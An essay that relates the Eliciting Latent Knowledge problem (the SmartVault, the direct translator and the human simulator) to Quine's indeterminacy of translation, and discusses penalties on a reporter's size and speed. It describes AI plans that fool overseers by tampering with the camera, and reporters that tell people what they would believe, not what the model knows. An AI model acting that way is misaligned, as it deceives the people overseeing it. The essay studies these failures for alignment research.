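# Do mechanistic differences between a direct translator and a human simulator fix what a model's states mean?

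## What are the direct translator and the human simulator?

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the AI safety problem of getting a trained model to report what it has learned about a situation, including facts that the people in charge of it cannot check. This is difficult because when developers train a model to answer questions, people decide which answers score well. As long as those people are right, the model can earn a perfect score either by giving true answers or by giving the answers people believe are true, since the two are the same.

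*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), written for the Alignment Research Center, describes two imaginary systems that could pass the same training. The direct translator puts the model's own picture of the world into human language. The human simulator works out what a person would say after seeing the same observations, and says that. Some researchers hope to tell the two apart by looking at how they work inside. But the philosopher W. V. O. Quine argued from 1960 onwards that there is often no fact about which translation of a language is the right one. If he was right, it is unclear what would make only one of these systems a translator.

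### The SmartVault

The standard example is a building called the SmartVault, which guards a diamond. It has a camera and a large array of sensors and actuators that are too complicated for the owner to operate, so an AI system operates them. The core of that system is the predictor, a model trained to predict what the camera will record if the vault carries out a given sequence of actions, based on the footage so far. People judge whether predicted footage looks good, and another model learns to imitate their judgments. A search procedure then picks the actions whose predicted footage this second model rates highest.

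The search selects plans by how good their footage looks, so a plan that swaps the diamond for a convincing fake scores as well as one that protects it. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022) retells the problem with a thief who tapes a photograph of the diamond over the camera lens. Training then pushes the vault towards helping thieves do this, because it earns the same good ratings as stopping them. Christiano and colleagues think adding cameras is sensible but not enough, partly because it may stop working once the plans become sophisticated, and partly because an owner who keeps adding sensors to protect the diamond from his own security system is already in a bad position.

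The predictor's internal state is a more promising place to look, because the predictor also has to forecast footage from after a deception fails. Suppose a robber puts up a screen with a picture of the diamond on it and takes the diamond, and the screen rips an hour later. A predictor that correctly forecasts the rip must contain some trace of the screen in its internal state, even while the forecast footage still shows a diamond.

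So Christiano and colleagues add a reporter, which is an extra set of layers (a second output "head") attached to the same network. It uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions in ordinary language. The owner asks whether the diamond is still on its pedestal and rejects any plan for which the answer is no, without needing to understand how the theft would work.

The reporter needs training too, and people can only supply reliable labels for situations they understand. The baseline proposal is to train it on easy cases, where the AI operating the vault is weak enough that people can follow everything it does by watching the video and reading the list of actions. This AI sometimes tampers with the camera, but so clumsily that anybody would notice. The hope is that a reporter that answers correctly in these cases will still do so when a much stronger AI operates the vault.

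### The test case

Whether the hope is justified depends on what the predictor looks like inside, and nobody can inspect a model that doesn't exist yet. Christiano and colleagues therefore stipulate a test case in which the predictor and the mind of the person who labels the training data are both Bayes nets. They concede that no real model would be this tidy, but they argue that the case is possible and that a training method meant to work in the worst case must handle it. They also doubt that a messier predictor would make honest reporting any easier.

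A Bayes net is a set of variables, drawn as nodes, with arrows running from each variable to the ones that depend on it. Each node comes with a probability distribution over its own values, given the values of its parents (the nodes whose arrows point at it). Multiplying these together gives a probability for every complete state of affairs that the net can describe:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

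Three of the predictor's nodes stand for things that people can also see: the first part of the video (v₁), the action sequence (a) and the second part of the video (v₂). The remaining nodes, m, are hidden and can stand for anything from the voltage on a wire to whether the diamond is in the room. To make a prediction, the predictor fixes v₁ and a at their actual values, computes the joint distribution over everything else, P(m, v₂ | v₁, a), and outputs the part that concerns v₂. If it predicts an image of a diamond because a robber will tamper with the camera, some part of m must represent the tampering.

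The labeller has her own net, with different hidden nodes, h. She sees both parts of the video and the actions, infers a distribution P(h | v₁, a, v₂), and answers each question from the relevant nodes. For a question about the diamond, she uses her node for its location, which might take the values "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country".

The reporter can reproduce her answers in two quite different ways:

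- **Direct translator:** m → fill in h by applying a function f to m → answer
- **Human simulator:** v₁, a, v₂ → fill in h by running the labeller's own inference → answer

The direct translator has one function for each of the labeller's nodes. Suppose the predictor has one node for every point (x, y, z) in space, whose value is whatever occupies that point, and no node for the diamond's location. The function for the labeller's location node loops over the points until it finds the diamond, then sets her node to whichever of her options covers those coordinates. If the diamond has gone a very long way, the function sets the node to "out of the country". The reporter then answers as the labeller would if her nodes had those values.

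The human simulator does not use m. It takes only the actions and the video, including the predicted second half, from the predictor and computes what the labeller would conclude from them. In effect, it fills her nodes with what she would believe after watching the footage, whereas the direct translator fills them with what she ought to believe about the situation.

Christiano and colleagues admit that they cannot precisely specify the functions in f, or even show that such functions exist. Their intuition is that both nets predict well because each has some real correspondence to the world, and that direct translation combines the two correspondences, going from the predictor's nodes to reality and from reality to the labeller's nodes. They set the difficulty aside because in their examples, such as the diamond, anyone can see what the direct translator should answer. They also mention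 a hard case, in which people explain influenza by miasma (bad air) while the AI represents viruses. They sketch how a reporter might sensibly answer questions about miasma, but they consider what it should do a philosophical problem.

### Where the answers come apart

The table puts one question, "Is the diamond in the vault?", to both reporters in four situations.

| Situation | What the camera shows | What the predictor represents | Direct translator | Human simulator |
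|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond safe | The diamond on its pedestal | The diamond on its pedestal, the camera working | Yes | Yes |
| Obvious theft | A robber walking off with the diamond | The diamond gone, the camera working | No | No |
| Obvious tampering | A hand taking the diamond, then a crooked photograph sliding over the lens | The diamond gone, a photograph over the lens | No | No |
| Undetectable tampering | The diamond on its pedestal, nothing amiss | The diamond gone, a false image reaching the camera | No | Yes |

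Training covers only the first three rows, because people cannot label the last one correctly. Anyone who watched that footage would say the diamond was safe. The two reporters give identical answers on the labeled rows, so they have identical loss (the measure of error that training reduces), and it isn't obvious which of them training would produce.

Training is, if anything, more likely to produce the human simulator. The labels record what people concluded, and Christiano and colleagues call predicting those conclusions in some sense the correct way to produce the labels. If a labeller makes a mistake, the human simulator copies it, while the direct translator loses points for being right. Astral Codex Ten makes the same observation about a language model that has learned to say that a broken mirror brings seven years of bad luck. Its trainers mark superstitious answers wrong and non-superstitious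 ones right. If they mislabel even one answer, the rule "say what the questioner thinks is true" fits the labels better than "tell the truth". If they label every answer correctly, the two rules fit equally well.

### Three grades of agreement

"The two reporters agree" can mean several things, some far stronger than others, and much of the later argument depends on which one is meant.

The weakest is agreement on the training set, which the first three rows show. A single correctly labelled example of the fourth kind would break that agreement, so Christiano and colleagues look for ways to get such examples. One is to have a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the other people watching, and then supply the labels. Say there are a hundred software vulnerabilities in the camera that a person could think of. The operator happens to think of three and builds a plan around number 9.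 An observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing wrong, and concludes that the diamond is safe. A reporter that simulates this observer gives the same wrong answer, which the operator's label contradicts.

It doesn't expose a slightly better simulator. Everything the operator did makes sense within the human picture of the world, and an observer who patiently checked all hundred vulnerabilities would have caught it. A reporter that does the best inference it can within the human net will also catch it, at least whenever the predictor does. Christiano and colleagues then suppose that AI assistants teach people a great deal of new science, so that the operator can carry out and label plans that nobody could previously have understood. The reporter can still match the operator's labels by inferring within the enlarged human picture. It can't report anything that the predictor has learned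 in training but that human science, even with AI assistance and comparable resources, has not discovered. Their example is an attack that corrupts the camera's memory by exploiting a property of transistors that people don't know about.

The direct translator and the improved reporter agree on every case that people can check. Christiano and colleagues still call the improved reporter a human simulator, although it now simulates a much better informed human than the original did. As far as people and their assistants could tell, it would answer every training question accurately. But the two reporters still disagree about some possible situations in which the diamond really is gone. In those situations, one reporter would tell the owner something false, and he couldn't find out which one by asking questions whose answers he can check.

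The strongest grade is agreement on every possible input. The SmartVault is too rich to supply it, since somebody can always deceive a camera, but a much duller vault will do. This one has a single shelf behind a window, with a hatch underneath. Nobody can tamper with the window, and anyone who looks through it sees whatever is on the shelf. Let d₀ be 1 if the diamond starts on the shelf and 0 if it doesn't, and let a be 1 if the vault opens the hatch, which drops the diamond out of sight for good. The predictor computes

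d₁ = d₀ × (1 − a), and then v = d₁,

where v is the predicted view through the window. The direct translator reads d₁. The human simulator reads v and applies the inference that people in this world make, which is to believe what they see.

There are only four possible inputs. Both reporters answer yes if the diamond starts on the shelf and the hatch stays shut, and no on the other three. None of these inputs could fool a person, so none could distinguish a reporter that tracks the diamond from one that tracks what people would say about it.

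The mechanisms still differ. If an engineer set d₁ to 0 inside the network while holding v at 1, the direct translator would answer "no" and the human simulator would answer "yes". But the vault never produces that combination by itself, so their answers never differ in ordinary use.

In this vault, the node d₁ counts as "the diamond node" because whoever drew the diagram labeled it "diamond". On every input, its value matches both the presence of the diamond and the view through the window. Someone else could label the same node "view to come" and predict exactly as well.

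Christiano and colleagues care about what causes an output as well as the output itself, at least in single cases. In one of their examples, Alice asks Bob for the capital of France and he says "Paris". He may be recalling what he learned at school. Or somebody may have hollowed out that part of his brain and installed a tiny machine that computes the answer and drives his neurons to say the word. Alice hears the same word either way, but they think it would be unambiguously wrong to explain his answer in the second case by his schooling.

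"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" concludes that, in the SmartVault example, many reporters will do well on any data that people can label, and some of those will behave badly elsewhere. A method for choosing between them therefore seems to need information beyond their answers, so the paper turns to penalties on a reporter's complexity, running time and other internal features.

### Quine's linguist

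Quine imagined a linguist who meets a people whose language nobody has ever translated. She has no dictionary, interpreter or related language, so she has to work from what the speakers do and what is happening around them. Quine called this radical translation. When a rabbit runs past and a speaker says "Gavagai", the linguist writes down "Lo, a rabbit" as a guess. She tests it by asking "Gavagai?" on other occasions and noting whether the speaker assents or dissents. Her goal is a translation manual that pairs every sentence of the foreign language with sentences of her own.

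The guess about the rabbit may pass every test, but so will others. Whenever a rabbit is present, so are an undetached part of a rabbit and a brief temporal stage of one. Pointing doesn't help, because pointing at a rabbit is also pointing at its parts and stages. The linguist could point to the ear and then to the foot and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. But to ask this, she must already have translated the speaker's expression for "is the same as". A rival linguist can translate that expression as "is part of the same rabbit", and then the speaker's "yes" supports rabbit parts. Each translation manual can be made to fit the evidence by changing how it translates other words. Quine held that rival manuals can fit everything speakers are disposed to say, and he argued for this separately for single terms and for whole sentences.

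Underdetermination means that the available evidence fits several hypotheses, although one of them may still be true. Indeterminacy means that several translations fit all the facts, so none is uniquely correct. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes the first as a thesis about knowledge and the second as a thesis about what there is to know. The linguist Noam Chomsky objected in 1968 that underdetermination affects every science, and nobody infers from it that there are no facts about tables and trees, so we shouldn't infer that there are no facts about translation. Quine replied that Chomsky had missed the distinction, because settling on a complete theory of nature also settles the facts about tables and trees but leaves the choice between translation manuals open.

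### The question

If the predictor takes the place of the foreign speaker, a reporter is a proposed translation manual that pairs the predictor's internal states with English sentences. Most of what worries ELK researchers then looks like ordinary underdetermination. In the last row of the table, the diamond is gone whichever reporter the training produced, and the owner's only difficulty is that he can't tell from his evidence which one he has. In the same spirit, Christiano and colleagues describe facts such as whether someone has tampered with a camera as straightforward and not "philosophically fraught", and they believe that there should be some correct reporter to find. They suggest that people who could study the predictor's net at length might feel the right correspondence "click into place".

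The click would not have reassured Quine, who thought that whichever scheme comes to mind first tends to feel like the only one. The diamond's absence doesn't by itself settle what the predictor's states mean either. It makes "no" the true answer to the owner's question, but "no" is a correct translation only if the predictor's state means that the diamond is gone. A defender of the human simulator could say that "Is the diamond in the vault?" translates into the predictor's terms as "Would a person who saw this footage say that the diamond is in the vault?", and that the predictor's states support a "yes" to that question. This translation manual is perverse, and in the SmartVault it gives the owner an answer he would reject if he could see behind the screen. In the vault with the window, however, it never gives him a wrong answer.

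The natural reply is that the perverse manual gets the mechanism wrong. One reporter reads the part of the network that tracks the diamond, and the other works out from the picture what a person would think. These are physical facts about two computations, and Quine's linguist had no such facts, only assent and dissent. The question is whether they are the facts that Quine said translation lacks. If they are, how a reporter arrives at "no" can make "no" the right translation of the predictor's state, even where all the possible answers together don't settle the translation.

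## Did Quine's claim leave out what happens inside the speaker?

Quine's linguist never looks inside a speaker's head, whereas an engineer can read every number in a network. Whether this access lets the engineer avoid the linguist's difficulty depends on why Quine confined the linguist to outward behaviour. In some places he argued that nothing inside the speaker bears on what the speaker's words mean (the behavioural version of his thesis). In others he claimed that rival translations would fit even a complete physical description of the speaker, including the brain (the physicalist version). Someone who rejects the behavioural version still has to answer the physicalist one.

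### The behavioural version

In *Word and Object*, Quine (1960) stated the thesis in terms of what speakers are disposed to do. He claimed that translation manuals could all fit "the totality of speech dispositions" and still conflict with one another. In countless places, they would translate the same foreign sentence into English sentences that are not even loosely equivalent. A disposition covers what a speaker would do if asked, so the evidence includes his responses to every question the linguist could ask, even those she never has time for.

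Quine had considered a blunter version of his claim, in which two men share all their dispositions to speak yet mean quite different things. He saw that a reader could call this meaningless, since a difference in meaning that doesn't show up in any disposition seems to be no difference. Stating the claim in terms of translation avoids this objection, because readers can see how the rival manuals differ.

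Quine defined the stimulus meaning of a sentence to specify exactly what evidence the linguist has. Its affirmative half is the class of stimulations that would prompt the speaker to assent. A stimulation σ belongs to this class if there is another stimulation σ′ such that the speaker would dissent if given σ′ and asked, but would assent if then given σ and asked again. The change of answer shows that σ prompted the assent. The negative half is defined the same way, with assent and dissent swapped. For a sentence like "Gavagai", the stimulations are patterns of light reaching the eye over a short period. Quine insisted that they are not rabbits, because a counterfeit rabbit can produce the same pattern.

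Quine's linguist deliberately looks no further into the speaker than the eye. Quine wrote that looking deep into the speaker's head "would be inappropriate even if feasible", because each speaker's neural wiring and history of habits are peculiar to him, and the linguist wants the usage that his community taught him.

Quine (1987), in *Indeterminacy of Translation Again*, defended this with an argument about learning. A child learns language by watching other people speak and having them approve or correct his attempts. They can do this only at what Quine called checkpoints, where they can compare an utterance with a situation they share. What goes on in the child's mind between checkpoints makes no difference to how well he has mastered the language. Quine concluded that a translation manual can be right or wrong only about verbal behaviour, and he said explicitly that he was making no claims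 about hidden neural mechanisms. On this view, if two translators disagree about a sentence and no behaviour could bear on their disagreement, there is no fact about which of them is right.

Quine agreed with critics who called the thesis a consequence of his behaviourism. He thought linguists had to be behaviourists, though psychologists could choose. He repeated this in his late book *Pursuit of Truth*, as Decock (2010) notes in *Quine's Antimentalism in Linguistics*.

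The argument has an obvious gap, because what a word means to someone who has learned it may go beyond how other people taught it to him. Yoes reports a related complaint that science uses many theoretical terms for things nobody observes, so a theory of language should be free to use "meaning" and "synonymous" in the same way. On this view, indeterminacy is unsurprising because it follows from the behaviourist assumptions.

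### The physicalist version

Quine's other version of the claim covers all physical facts, not just behaviour. In *Theories and Things* (1981), he explained that by "no fact of the matter" between two translation manuals, he meant that both were compatible with all the same distributions of states over elementary particles. He called such manuals physically equivalent. Taylor (2016), in *Quine on matters of fact*, treats this as Quine's official account. *Quine's notion of fact of the matter* also takes the phrase to concern reality outside language, as physics ultimately describes it.

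Quine's claim draws on a general physicalism, which he also developed in the essay "Facts of the Matter" (1977). The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his clearest statement of it: "Nothing happens in the world … without some redistribution of microphysical states". Microphysical states settle how hot a body is, for example, because its temperature depends on the average kinetic energy of its molecules. Quine claims that they don't settle translation, so even if the state of every particle were fixed, the speaker's sentences could still be translated into English in rival ways.

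The physicalist version of Quine's claim leaves out nothing inside the speaker, because neurons consist of particles, and so do the chips that run a predictor. The rival manuals would have to fit a complete record of a network's weights and activations, among other facts. So the objection that Quine's linguist lacked a brain scan doesn't apply to this version.

Quine (1970) addressed brain scans directly in *On the Reasons for Indeterminacy of Translation*. He thought that picturing the speaker as a black box could mislead people, because it suggests that the right translation is hidden inside and that learning more about the physiology of thought would reveal it. He denied that the problem was one of hidden facts. He allowed that one might expect "a distinctive physical mechanism behind every genuinely distinct mental state", but he would not grant one for every distinction that people can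 phrase in traditional talk about the mind.

Quine had no general objection to using mechanisms to tell mental states apart, which matters for the two reporters. If an engineer found that a network tracked the diamond with one mechanism and its picture with another, Quine could have accepted that as a real difference. He doubted pairs of descriptions, such as "believes theory A" and "believes theory B", that might correspond to no difference in the brain.

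### Two routes to indeterminacy

In the same paper, Quine complained that readers had made too much of "Gavagai". They thought his doctrine of indeterminacy rested on the example, and hoped to refute the doctrine by solving it. He gave two ways of arguing for indeterminacy, which he called pressing from above and pressing from below.

Pressing from above starts with physics. Every sentence that could report an observable event can be paired with every date and place, whether or not anybody was there to look. Quine held that all the true sentences this produces, taken together, still don't settle physical theory. Two theories, A and B, could contradict each other and agree on every possible observation.

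Suppose the linguist meets a foreign physicist. She begins by matching his observation sentences with hers. To translate his theoretical sentences, she has to guess at the meanings of words and constructions, and she checks her guesses mainly by whether his theory and her translation of it imply the same observations. But A and B imply the same observations. So even if she adopts A as her own physics, she is free to translate him as believing A or as believing B.

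She might find that one of these translations is much simpler, or that both need such tortuous rules that she would do better to credit him with some other theory, or with no coherent theory at all. Quine's case needs a third outcome, in which both translations work about equally well, with a little awkwardness in different places. She will then end up with whichever manual she thought of first, because neither showing the physicist new data nor questioning him about theory will help her choose. Both theories fit all data, and the questions are in his language, so each manual translates them and his replies in its own way.

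Quine pointed out that someone who thinks observation leaves only the most theoretical parts of physics unsettled need accept indeterminacy of translation only there. He himself thought observation also leaves ordinary traits of ordinary bodies unsettled. A diamond on a pedestal is an ordinary body, so if a reader doubts that two theories could agree on all possible observations but disagree about whether the diamond is there, the argument from above gives that reader no reason to think the owner's question has rival translations.

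Pressing from below starts with single terms. Quine conceded that the sentence "Gavagai", taken as a whole, has a unique translation as far as stimulus meaning goes. "Rabbit", "Rabbit stage" and "Undetached rabbit part" all have the same stimulus meaning, so any of them will do. Only the reference of the term is open. This affects the translation of whole sentences if the linguist's choice for the term makes a material difference to how some longer sentence is translated.

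An example from the philosopher Gilbert Harman shows how that can happen. Mathematicians can build the whole numbers out of sets in more than one way. John von Neumann identified each number with the set of all smaller numbers, and Ernst Zermelo identified each number after zero with the set containing only its predecessor:

- **Von Neumann:** 5 = {0, 1, 2, 3, 4}, so "3 ∈ 5" is true.
- **Zermelo:** 5 = {4}, so "3 ∈ 5" is false.

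Both constructions give the same arithmetic. But, as Quine acknowledged, "3 is a member of 5" is nonsense outside set theory, so the sentence has no prior use on which the translations could differ. He also gave a real example in which the translation of a sentence is settled but the translation of its terms isn't. Japanese uses classifiers, words that go with a number when people count things. In the phrase for "five oxen", a linguist can take the animal classifier as part of the number and the noun as "ox", or take the noun as "cattle" and the classifier as "head of". The whole phrase means five oxen either way.

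In *On Katz and Indeterminacy of Translation*, Brahm finds a third argument in Quine's essay "Epistemology Naturalized". It combines the view that a sentence's meaning consists in the experiences that would confirm or disconfirm it with the view that theoretical sentences can be tested against experience only in groups. If both are right, a single theoretical sentence has no confirming experiences of its own, so it has no meaning of its own for a translation to preserve. This argument does not depend on rival physical theories or on the example of rabbit parts.

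The three arguments concern what people could observe, what a speaker could point to, and what experience could confirm. None has a premise about how the speaker produces his sentences.

### Do the arguments reach the physicalist version?

In the collection *Words and Objections* (1969), Quine answered Chomsky's charge that indeterminacy is just ordinary underdetermination. In a passage that Brahm quotes, Quine asked the reader to take a fully realistic view of nature and consider all the truths about it, "known and unknown, observable and unobservable, past and future". He claimed that indeterminacy "withstands even all this truth".

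The reply makes clear that Quine meant something stronger than underdetermination, but it doesn't show that he was right. If the totality includes truths about what speakers mean, then it settles translation. If it leaves them out, Quine needs a reason, and the reason can't be that there are no such truths. His physicalism gives him one, since it requires the physical truths to settle all the others. But then he has to show that the physical truths don't settle translation. His argument of "pressing from above" doesn't show this, because it required the manuals to match only the physicist's observation sentences. It doesn't rule out that a physicist who believes A and one who believes B would assent to all the same observation sentences and still differ somewhere in the brain.

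Michael Friedman pressed this difficulty in *Physicalism and the Indeterminacy of Translation* (1975). He asked whether Quine's arguments show that all the physical facts together leave translation open, and concluded that the arguments don't show this. Taylor similarly argues that even if we grant Quine every premise and step, what follows is strictly weaker than the claim that rival manuals are physically equivalent.

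Quine could close the gap in his argument by denying that anything inside the speaker is relevant. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy interprets him as holding that the physical facts relevant to translation are facts about observable behaviour. But this brings back the behavioural premise. The physicalist version of his claim therefore covers what happens inside the speaker, but his case for it depends on a premise that treats those internal facts as irrelevant.

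John Searle objected on different grounds in *Indeterminacy, Empiricism, and the First Person* (1987). When he says "rabbit", he knows that he means rabbits and not rabbit stages or undetached rabbit parts. Behaviourism can't recover this distinction, and Searle took that as a refutation of behaviourism. Writing in the same journal that year, Quine disagreed with critics who thought his thesis reduced behaviourism to absurdity. A Quinean can answer that "By 'rabbit' I mean rabbits" is also an English sentence, and that anyone who systematically reinterprets the word will reinterpret it in both places.

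Many people will still find Searle's point persuasive about themselves, but it is of little use with a predictor. Searle can consult his own case, whereas the vault's network produces words only through the reporter. Suppose the owner asks whether the predictor's state concerns the diamond itself or only how things look, and the reporter outputs "the diamond itself". If people would mark that answer correct, training rewards it whether the reporter is a direct translator or a human simulator.

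### What looking inside changes

Bostrom (1995), in *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy*, divides one of Quine's formulations into two claims: that Quine has described all the relevant evidence, and that divergent translation manuals fit that evidence. Bostrom also complains that Quine never specified exactly what counts as evidence, which leaves the thesis as vague as his notion of evidence.

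Access to the internals undermines the claim that Quine has described all the relevant evidence, at least for a predictor. He argued for that claim on the grounds that people learn a language from one another through behavior they can all observe. The predictor's internal states came instead from training, which compared its predicted footage with real footage and adjusted numbers throughout the network, and no community of speakers shares the result. Quine's linguist wanted to avoid the idiosyncrasies of one man's wiring because she was studying a public language, but the predictor's owner wants a translation of its particular wiring.

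Quine's picture of learning fits the reporter far better. The reporter learns to answer in English from labels that people supply. These labels act as checkpoints, and how the reporter gets from its input to an answer doesn't affect its score. Quine wasn't worried about this in the human case. He wrote in 1987 that a good translation manual fits every checkpoint, and that whatever never shows up at one "can do no harm". But his checkpoints include everything speakers are disposed to do, while the labels cover only situations that people understand, so the owner can still lose his diamond because of a difference the labels miss.

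The other claim, that divergent manuals fit the evidence, is harder to assess once the evidence includes the whole physical state of the network. Quine did not establish the claim for that kind of evidence. But having more evidence does not by itself refute it, because the manuals might fit the additional facts too.

Jerrold Katz argued in *The Refutation of Indeterminacy* (1988) that real translators, unlike Quine's linguist, have independent controls that can decide between rival translation manuals. Brahm replied that anyone can impose a control by adopting some objective test for which terms count as synonymous, even if there are no meanings for the test to track. A rule such as "prefer the reporter that reads the predictor's hidden nodes" is a control of this kind. It might sort reporters well, but to refute Quine, someone would still have to argue that it sorts them by whether they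 translate correctly.

Indeterminacy may matter less here than it seems to. Quine thought it meant that there were many acceptable translations, not that translation was impossible, and the remarks collected in *On How to Avoid the Indeterminacy of Translation* show that his target was the idea of propositions as the fixed meanings of sentences. The owner of the SmartVault could accept many translation manuals, provided that they all give the answer "no" when the diamond has gone. He still needs to know whether the human simulator is one of these acceptable manuals.

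### The predictor as speaker

Once the predictor is the speaker and the reporter is the manual, the rest of Quine's jungle scene has counterparts in the vault too:

| In the jungle | In the SmartVault |
|---|---|
| The speaker | The predictor |
| What stimulates him | The first part of the video and the action sequence |
| His sentences | The predictor's internal states |
| His observable behaviour | The predicted second part of the video |
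| The linguist's language | The labeller's English |
| The translation manual | The reporter |

Quine's example doesn't fit the predictor perfectly. The predictor never assents to anything, so nobody can point at a pedestal and ask it "Gavagai?", as Quine's linguist would ask a speaker. But an engineer can run it on any video and any actions, as often as she likes, and record all its internal states.

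The two reporters play the part of translation manuals, so the mechanistic difference between them is a difference between manuals. Two Quechua dictionaries may differ in ink, paper and binding, but those differences don't help anyone decide what a Quechua speaker means. Quine's physical equivalence concerns the facts that the manuals have to fit, which are facts about the speaker and his surroundings. Either reporter could be attached to the same predictor with the same internal states, and the choice of reporter wouldn't change what those states mean. So even the physicalist version of Quine's thesis is compatible with a direct translator and a human simulator working by different mechanisms.

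Machinery could still matter through the connection between the reporter and the predictor, that is, through which of the predictor's states the reporter uses and what it does with them. Ink has no such connection to a speaker.

One can also treat the predictor and its reporter together as a single speaker of English. The direct translator and the human simulator then belong to two different speakers, and after undetectable tampering one answers "no" and the other answers "yes". Quine's puzzle concerned two manuals for one speaker with one set of dispositions, so this arrangement doesn't reproduce it either.

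### Why the human simulator is not a rival manual

A linguist could ignore what the native says, look at whatever he is looking at, and write down what she would say herself. When a rabbit runs past and he says "Gavagai", she writes "Rabbit", and her notebook matches that of a colleague who translates what he says. If somebody then puts a stuffed rabbit in the grass, the native, who helped to stuff it, dissents from "Gavagai?", but the linguist mistakes it for a live one and writes "Rabbit" again. Her notebook was never a translation of his language, since she could have filled it in without hearing a word of it.

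The human simulator works like this linguist, since it never uses the predictor's hidden nodes. In Quine's vocabulary, it calculates whether footage belongs to the affirmative stimulus meaning of the labeller's sentence "The diamond is in the vault", which is a fact about an English speaker. A false image reliably leads the simulator to the wrong answer because stimulus meaning depends on the pattern of light, and the false image produces the same pattern as a real diamond would.

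The simulator does use the predictor's output, the predicted second half of the video, but the labeller can watch that video without any translation. The simulator never uses the predictor's states that do need translating.

The two reporters also differ from Quine's rival manuals in where they disagree. His manuals give different English for the same foreign sentence, even when everyone has checked that sentence as thoroughly as possible. As Bostrom points out, each manual works on its own, but a translator can't alternate between them. The reporters disagree only where nobody can supply a correct label. In all the labelled cases they give identical English, so the owner could alternate between them without noticing.

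A defender of the human simulator could propose a reporter that works more like a real translation manual. It would read the predictor's hidden nodes and answer "yes" if they represent either a diamond on the pedestal or an image good enough to pass for one. Its answers about the diamond would still match the simulator's. It would follow the perverse manual, which translates "Is the diamond in the vault?" as "Would a person who saw the footage say the diamond is in the vault?"

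The predictor's own forecasts count against the perverse manual. Suppose the diamond is safe in one state, while in another a thief has taken it and put up a screen that will rip in an hour. If the footage stops before the rip, the manual gives the same report of both states. But given a longer stretch of video to predict, the predictor forecasts a diamond in one case and an empty pedestal in the other. A manual that fits all the predictor's dispositions has to mark this difference somewhere. Perhaps an ingenious enough one could do so in terms of what people would say later, or would say if they moved the screen, and Quine would have allowed that kind of compensation. Such a manual might be a true rival to the direct translator, but the human simulator isn't, because it doesn't mark the difference in any terms.

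This argument doesn't need access to the network's internals, because the forecasts are observable behaviour that Quine's linguist could have used. Even on the behavioural version of his thesis, the evidence would not support the human simulator in the SmartVault and the direct translator equally.

The argument no longer works in the small vault with the window, where the diamond is on the shelf exactly when it is in view. No two of the predictor's states there look the same but lead to different forecasts, so the simulator loses no information by reading the view. The only remaining objection is that it reads the wrong node. Whether there is a wrong node depends on whether d₁ means "diamond" or "view to come", and Quine's question is still open in this case.

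In the SmartVault, the reporters give different answers when tampering is undetectable. This proves that they are different, but it doesn't show which of them has translated the predictor's state correctly. Checking the pedestal might not show that either.

Suppose the predictor represents a theft hidden by a perfect false image, but the thief has in fact fled without the diamond. Asked whether the diamond is still there, the direct translator answers "no", which faithfully reports the predictor's mistaken state. The human simulator answers "yes", which is true but reports nothing about that state. Anyone who graded the two by checking the pedestal would wrongly pick the human simulator. To grade them properly, they would need to know what the predictor's state represents before hearing either answer. Christiano and colleagues could stipulate this in their test case because they drew the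 network and labelled its nodes, but a trained network has no such labels.

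## Which internal differences did the first proposals use?

If a model's nodes aren't labelled, a developer can't find the direct translator by checking which reporter reads the node for the diamond. After failing to find good enough labels, Christiano and colleagues looked for features that a training procedure could measure without knowing what any node stands for.

The last attempt at better labels was to have people change their own Bayes nets in whatever way would most improve their predictions of the footage. People might then know as much as the predictor and be able to label any plan. But the net that predicts best may contain no node for diamonds or robbers. Someone who adopted it could predict the footage very well and still not know how to answer the owner's question.

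So Christiano and colleagues add a penalty, which machine learning researchers call a regularizer, to the quantity that training minimises:

total loss = error on labelled questions + λ × penalty

λ sets the weight of the penalty. Both reporters answer every labelled question correctly, so training should favour the one with the lower penalty. Other researchers still try to solve the problem by changing the conditions of training. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), which uses the same two reporters to explain the problem, trains a language model under many standards of oversight in the hope that it will later answer as if to an ideal evaluator.

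A penalty can work even if the feature it measures only tends to accompany translation. Phrasebooks are usually thinner than encyclopedias, so someone could sort the two quite well in the dark by thickness. But thickness is only a correlate of being a phrasebook. Pairing the phrases of one language with those of another is a constituent, meaning that it is what makes a book a phrasebook. Christiano and colleagues needed only a correlate that never fails. Answering Quine requires a constituent, because a feature that merely accompanies the right translation can't be what makes it right.

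*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* rejects a penalty as soon as it can describe one possible predictor for which the penalty favours the human simulator. If the direct translator still translates and the human simulator still simulates in that case, the case also shows that the feature the penalty relies on isn't part of what makes a reporter a translator.

### Size

The simplest penalty applies to the reporter's complexity, which the sample code measures as the sum of the reporter's squared parameters. A human simulator has to contain the labeller's whole Bayes net, with all her concepts and the relations between them, while a direct translator needs only a function for each concept. The difference should be even larger for a reporter that answers a single question, because the translator then needs only a few concepts, but the simulator still needs the whole net to work out what the labeller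 would think.

Christiano and colleagues defeat this penalty by making the predictor bigger. The simulator's size depends on the labeller's net, so it stays the same. But the translator has to connect the labeller's concepts to the predictor's nodes, so it may have to grow. If the predictor represents rigid bodies, a short function can count the people in a room. The function gets longer if the predictor represents molecules, and longer again for atoms or fields. Christiano and colleagues admit that this example isn't realistic and that the predictor can't keep moving to finer levels of detail forever, but they think other mismatches between the two nets could have the same effect.

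They also give a more exact version set in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die at each step according to how many of their neighbours are alive. The people in this world see only how many cells are alive in each block of 1,000 by 1,000, and from these counts they infer objects, such as one of size five that moves diagonally. The predictor tracks the individual cells. The direct translator stores the pattern of cells that makes up each object and checks whether that pattern is at the place in question. The human simulator takes the counts and infers what people would infer from them.

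If the objects consist of far more cells, the translator's stored patterns and the time it needs to check them grow in proportion. The simulator's size and running time grow more slowly, assuming that people's observations become coarser as the objects get larger. Eventually the translator is both bigger and slower than the simulator. The penalty then falls more heavily on the translator, even though it still looks for patterns of cells and the simulator still reasons from counts.

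### Speed

Christiano and colleagues think penalising computation time is more promising, even though the Game of Life reverses the translator's advantage here too. The human simulator has to run an inference through the labeller's net to answer even one question. The translator can reuse the inference that the predictor has already done to forecast the video. A more powerful predictor does more of this inference, so the translator's advantage might grow with the predictor instead of disappearing.

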